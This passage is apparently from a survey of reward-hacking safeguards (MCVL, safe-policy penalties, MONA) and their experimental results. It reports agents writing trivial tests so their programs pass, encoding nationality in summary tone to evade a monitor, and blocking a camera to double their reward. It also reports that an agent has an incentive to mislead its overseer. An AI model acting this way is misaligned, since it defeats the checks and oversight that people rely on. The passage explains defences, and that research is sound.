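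The acceptance rule can also block legitimate corrections. Suppose the cleaning robot scratches the floor, and its owner starts subtracting points for it. A copy that learns from the penalty drives more carefully and cleans a little less, so it earns 0.9 per step according to the old reward model, while the other copy earns 1. Including the estimated value of what follows the ten steps, the careful copy scores about 9.3 and the other copy 10, so the robot discards the penalty. The same problem arose in the rocks and diamonds gridworld, where protecting a reward function also protected its mistakes.

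Small errors can go unchecked. In most of the gridworlds, the check ran only when the observed reward differed from the prediction by at least 0.05. If a false reading rose by 0.04 at a time and the reward model caught up after each rise, the reading could climb from 0 to 2 in 50 steps without triggering a check. Setting the threshold to zero would prevent this but greatly increase the number of checks.

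MCVL also needs clean initial data and an accurate simulator. Without any initial training, it did no better than the ordinary agent. In Box Moving, 300 training steps on clean data were enough for all ten runs. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only when the simulator tracked the true condition of the tomatoes, regardless of what the agent saw through the bucket. This assumption removes much of the difficulty, because the false reward in this task comes from the agent's mistaken view of the world.

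A learned simulator worked in Box Moving, but the other tasks used accurate simulators. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. MCVL compares only two policies at a time, so a flawed simulator may still rank them correctly. But the paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan with an imperfect model if it tolerates small errors. This limit matters for MCVL because its guarantee usually improves with longer simulations.

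Unfamiliar surroundings also made the check less reliable. In Absent Supervisor, it worked less consistently when the grid showed ten supervisors instead of one, although only the appearance had changed. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent could not move a rock back out of the goal area. Simulations that started with a rock already there gave both copies the same score, so Opryshko and colleagues had to start them from the beginning of the episode.

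Checks also require a lot of computation. With the default gridworld settings, one check takes 10,000 learning updates and 1,200 simulated steps. Most experiences do not trigger a check, so training in the robot tasks took only 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. A HalfCheetah run, for instance, went from 65 minutes to 272.

### Staying close to a safe policy

A more common safeguard penalises the agent for moving away from a policy that people already trust. Developers often train language models this way, penalising a model according to how much its word choices differ from those of an earlier version. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why this can work. Designers usually choose a reward that tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. That correlation may break down once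 an agent optimises speed, so the agent should stay fairly close to the behaviour that produced it.

In their method, the agent maximises

J_R(π) − λD(π, π_safe)

where J_R(π) is the policy's observed return, D measures how much the states and actions it reaches differ from those of the safe policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable λ gives a lower bound on how much the intended return improves. The weaker the correlation between observed and intended reward, the larger λ has to be. In their experiments, which included traffic control and blood-sugar regulation, this worked better than penalising differences in actions alone.

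The method needs a value of λ that rules out hacking but still allows improvement, and there may not be one. Suppose a safe but slow cleaning policy earns 5, the best honest policy earns 10 and idling in front of the faulty sensor earns 20. Let the distances from the slow policy be 2 for the best honest policy and 3 for idling. The agent prefers honest cleaning to the slow policy only if

10 − 2λ > 5, so λ < 2.5

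and it prefers honest cleaning to idling only if

10 − 2λ > 20 − 3λ, so λ > 10

No λ meets both conditions. If idling had a distance of 8 instead of 3, any λ between about 1.7 and 2.5 would meet both.

Opryshko and colleagues applied this test to their gridworlds, using the policy from the initial clean training as the safe one. They used two measures of distance and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. In Rocks and Diamonds, no λ worked in any of the ten runs. Depending on the version of the test, a workable λ existed in 0% to 60% of runs in Box Moving, 0% to 30% in Tomato Watering and 40% to 100% in Absent Supervisor. They did not train agents with the penalty, so these results show only whether the penalty could have ranked three given policies correctly. A better safe policy might have made the test easier to pass, but designers would need to have one.

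A stricter version of the method prepares for the worst intended reward that fits the known correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that a policy improves on the safe one by at least

rz − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²)

where r is the correlation between observed and intended reward under the safe policy, z is the gain in observed reward, and χ² is a measure of distance. Both rewards are in standard deviations under the safe policy. Suppose r is 0.5 and the observed reward rises by 2. At a distance of 5, the guaranteed improvement is 1 − 0.87 × 1 = 0.13. At a distance of 8, the bound is 1 − 0.87 × 2 = −0.73, so the policy might be worse than the safe one. The theorem says nothing about policies that reach situations the safe policy never does, because a correlation under the safe policy puts no limit on the rewards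 there.

In five test environments, the resulting policies did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Both methods need a good reference policy, and for language models the reference is usually a program that predicts text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that staying close to a predictive model of a trusted policy does not reliably control an advanced agent. Systems at the time were too weak to show this exact failure, but an experiment with a language model suggested it could matter in practice.

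### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent can also hack its reward through a plan whose separate steps all look harmless. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind address this by limiting how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

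where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, meaning the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. To train the agent, developers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and then update the policy as usual. Like decoupled approval, the method pairs a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer, but the overseer scores the action that the agent actually took.

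Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 0.1 for the tests' correctness, however thorough they are, and 1 if the program passes all of them. Thorough tests lead to an average total of 0.7 (0.1 for the tests and 0.6 for the program), while trivial tests lead to 1.1 (0.1 and 1). Ordinary reinforcement learning uses these totals, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. Under MONA, only the 0.1 counts when the agent writes the tests, so the agent has no reason to make them trivial.

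Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The overseer's approval of that action still counts toward the agent's reward, so the agent has a reason to mislead the overseer about the action.

### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in the language-model tasks.

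The first was the programming task just described, using a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash told to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more observed reward, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests.

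In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The correct answers in the data always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent earned about 0.4. The ordinary agent earned more, although a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never caught it. Its results became much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, so its decisions depended on nationality, which it had conveyed through the tone of its summaries.

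In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone, so the monitor was not the cause. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect the reward twice. In the original data, as reanalysed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), agents with ordinary training did this in 91.5% of episodes. MONA agents never did, and they completed the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

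MONA might have succeeded only because its agents never discovered the trick of blocking the camera. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked it. The agent unlearned the blocking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

An experiment with two agents bidding in a series of auctions could not show whether MONA prevents collusion, because ordinary training did not produce lasting collusion. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, and signalled their limits through their opening bids, but they always returned to competing.

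### The price of short-sightedness

An agent trained with MONA misses good plans that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game of the match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

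The method can still produce an agent better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer rates each move by how well they would do from the resulting position, and the agent always picks the best-rated move, the agent does at least as well as the overseer would. With perfect approval, it does as well as any agent could. The Camera Dropbox agent had to plan further ahead to do the task when it received no approval.

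Designers can compromise by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, this helped when the approval was inaccurate but made blocking the camera more likely. The agent could safely plan further ahead when blocking took more boxes, but designers usually don't know how long the shortest harmful plan is. Planning further ahead can also lead to worse results. In one small example, an agent earned 91 when it looked one step ahead but −91 when it looked two steps ahead.

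MONA does not address harmful actions that earn reward in a single step, such as a flattering reply or a program that only returns the answers needed to pass its tests. It also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks, since the agent may find one by accident or have other reasons to pursue it.

The source of the approval also affects how safe the method is. Hacking returned in the loan task when approval came from simulated outcomes. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal, expect the agent to score well and bid up the approval without explaining why. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for overseers to approve only steps that would help the overseers finish the task themselves, but this restricts the agent most. They expect a better balance if overseers judge how useful a step would be to the agent, without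 watching what it does next.

Heath tested Camera Dropbox with approval supplied by trained models. One model predicted the chance of intended behaviour, another predicted the chance of hacking, and the difference between the two predictions served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can barely do the task may also be unable to hack it, so the result does not show that learned approval is safe.

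### What each method has to trust

| Method | What has to be right | A case it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MCVL | The agent's early reward model and value estimate, and its simulator | A false reward that the reward model has already learned |
| Staying close to a safe policy | The safe policy, and the link between observed and intended reward under it | A hack that is no further from the safe policy than good behaviour is |
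| MONA | The overseer's judgement of each step | A harmful action that pays off immediately |

MCVL and MONA seem to fail in different environments, though Opryshko and colleagues did not compare them. In Camera Dropbox, pushing in a box always earns a reward of 1, and the hack is to earn it twice. A reward model trained on clean data would probably predict the same reward for the second box, so MCVL would not detect the hack. In Box Moving, the faulty cell gives an immediate reward of 5. A MONA agent standing next to it would press it unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed that reward.

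Both methods could fail on the *CoastRunners* boat, because its targets give points immediately and a reward model trained on ordinary races would already assign them value. Penalizing distance from a safe policy looks more promising here. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning and looks nothing like a normal race, so even a modest penalty might keep the boat racing.
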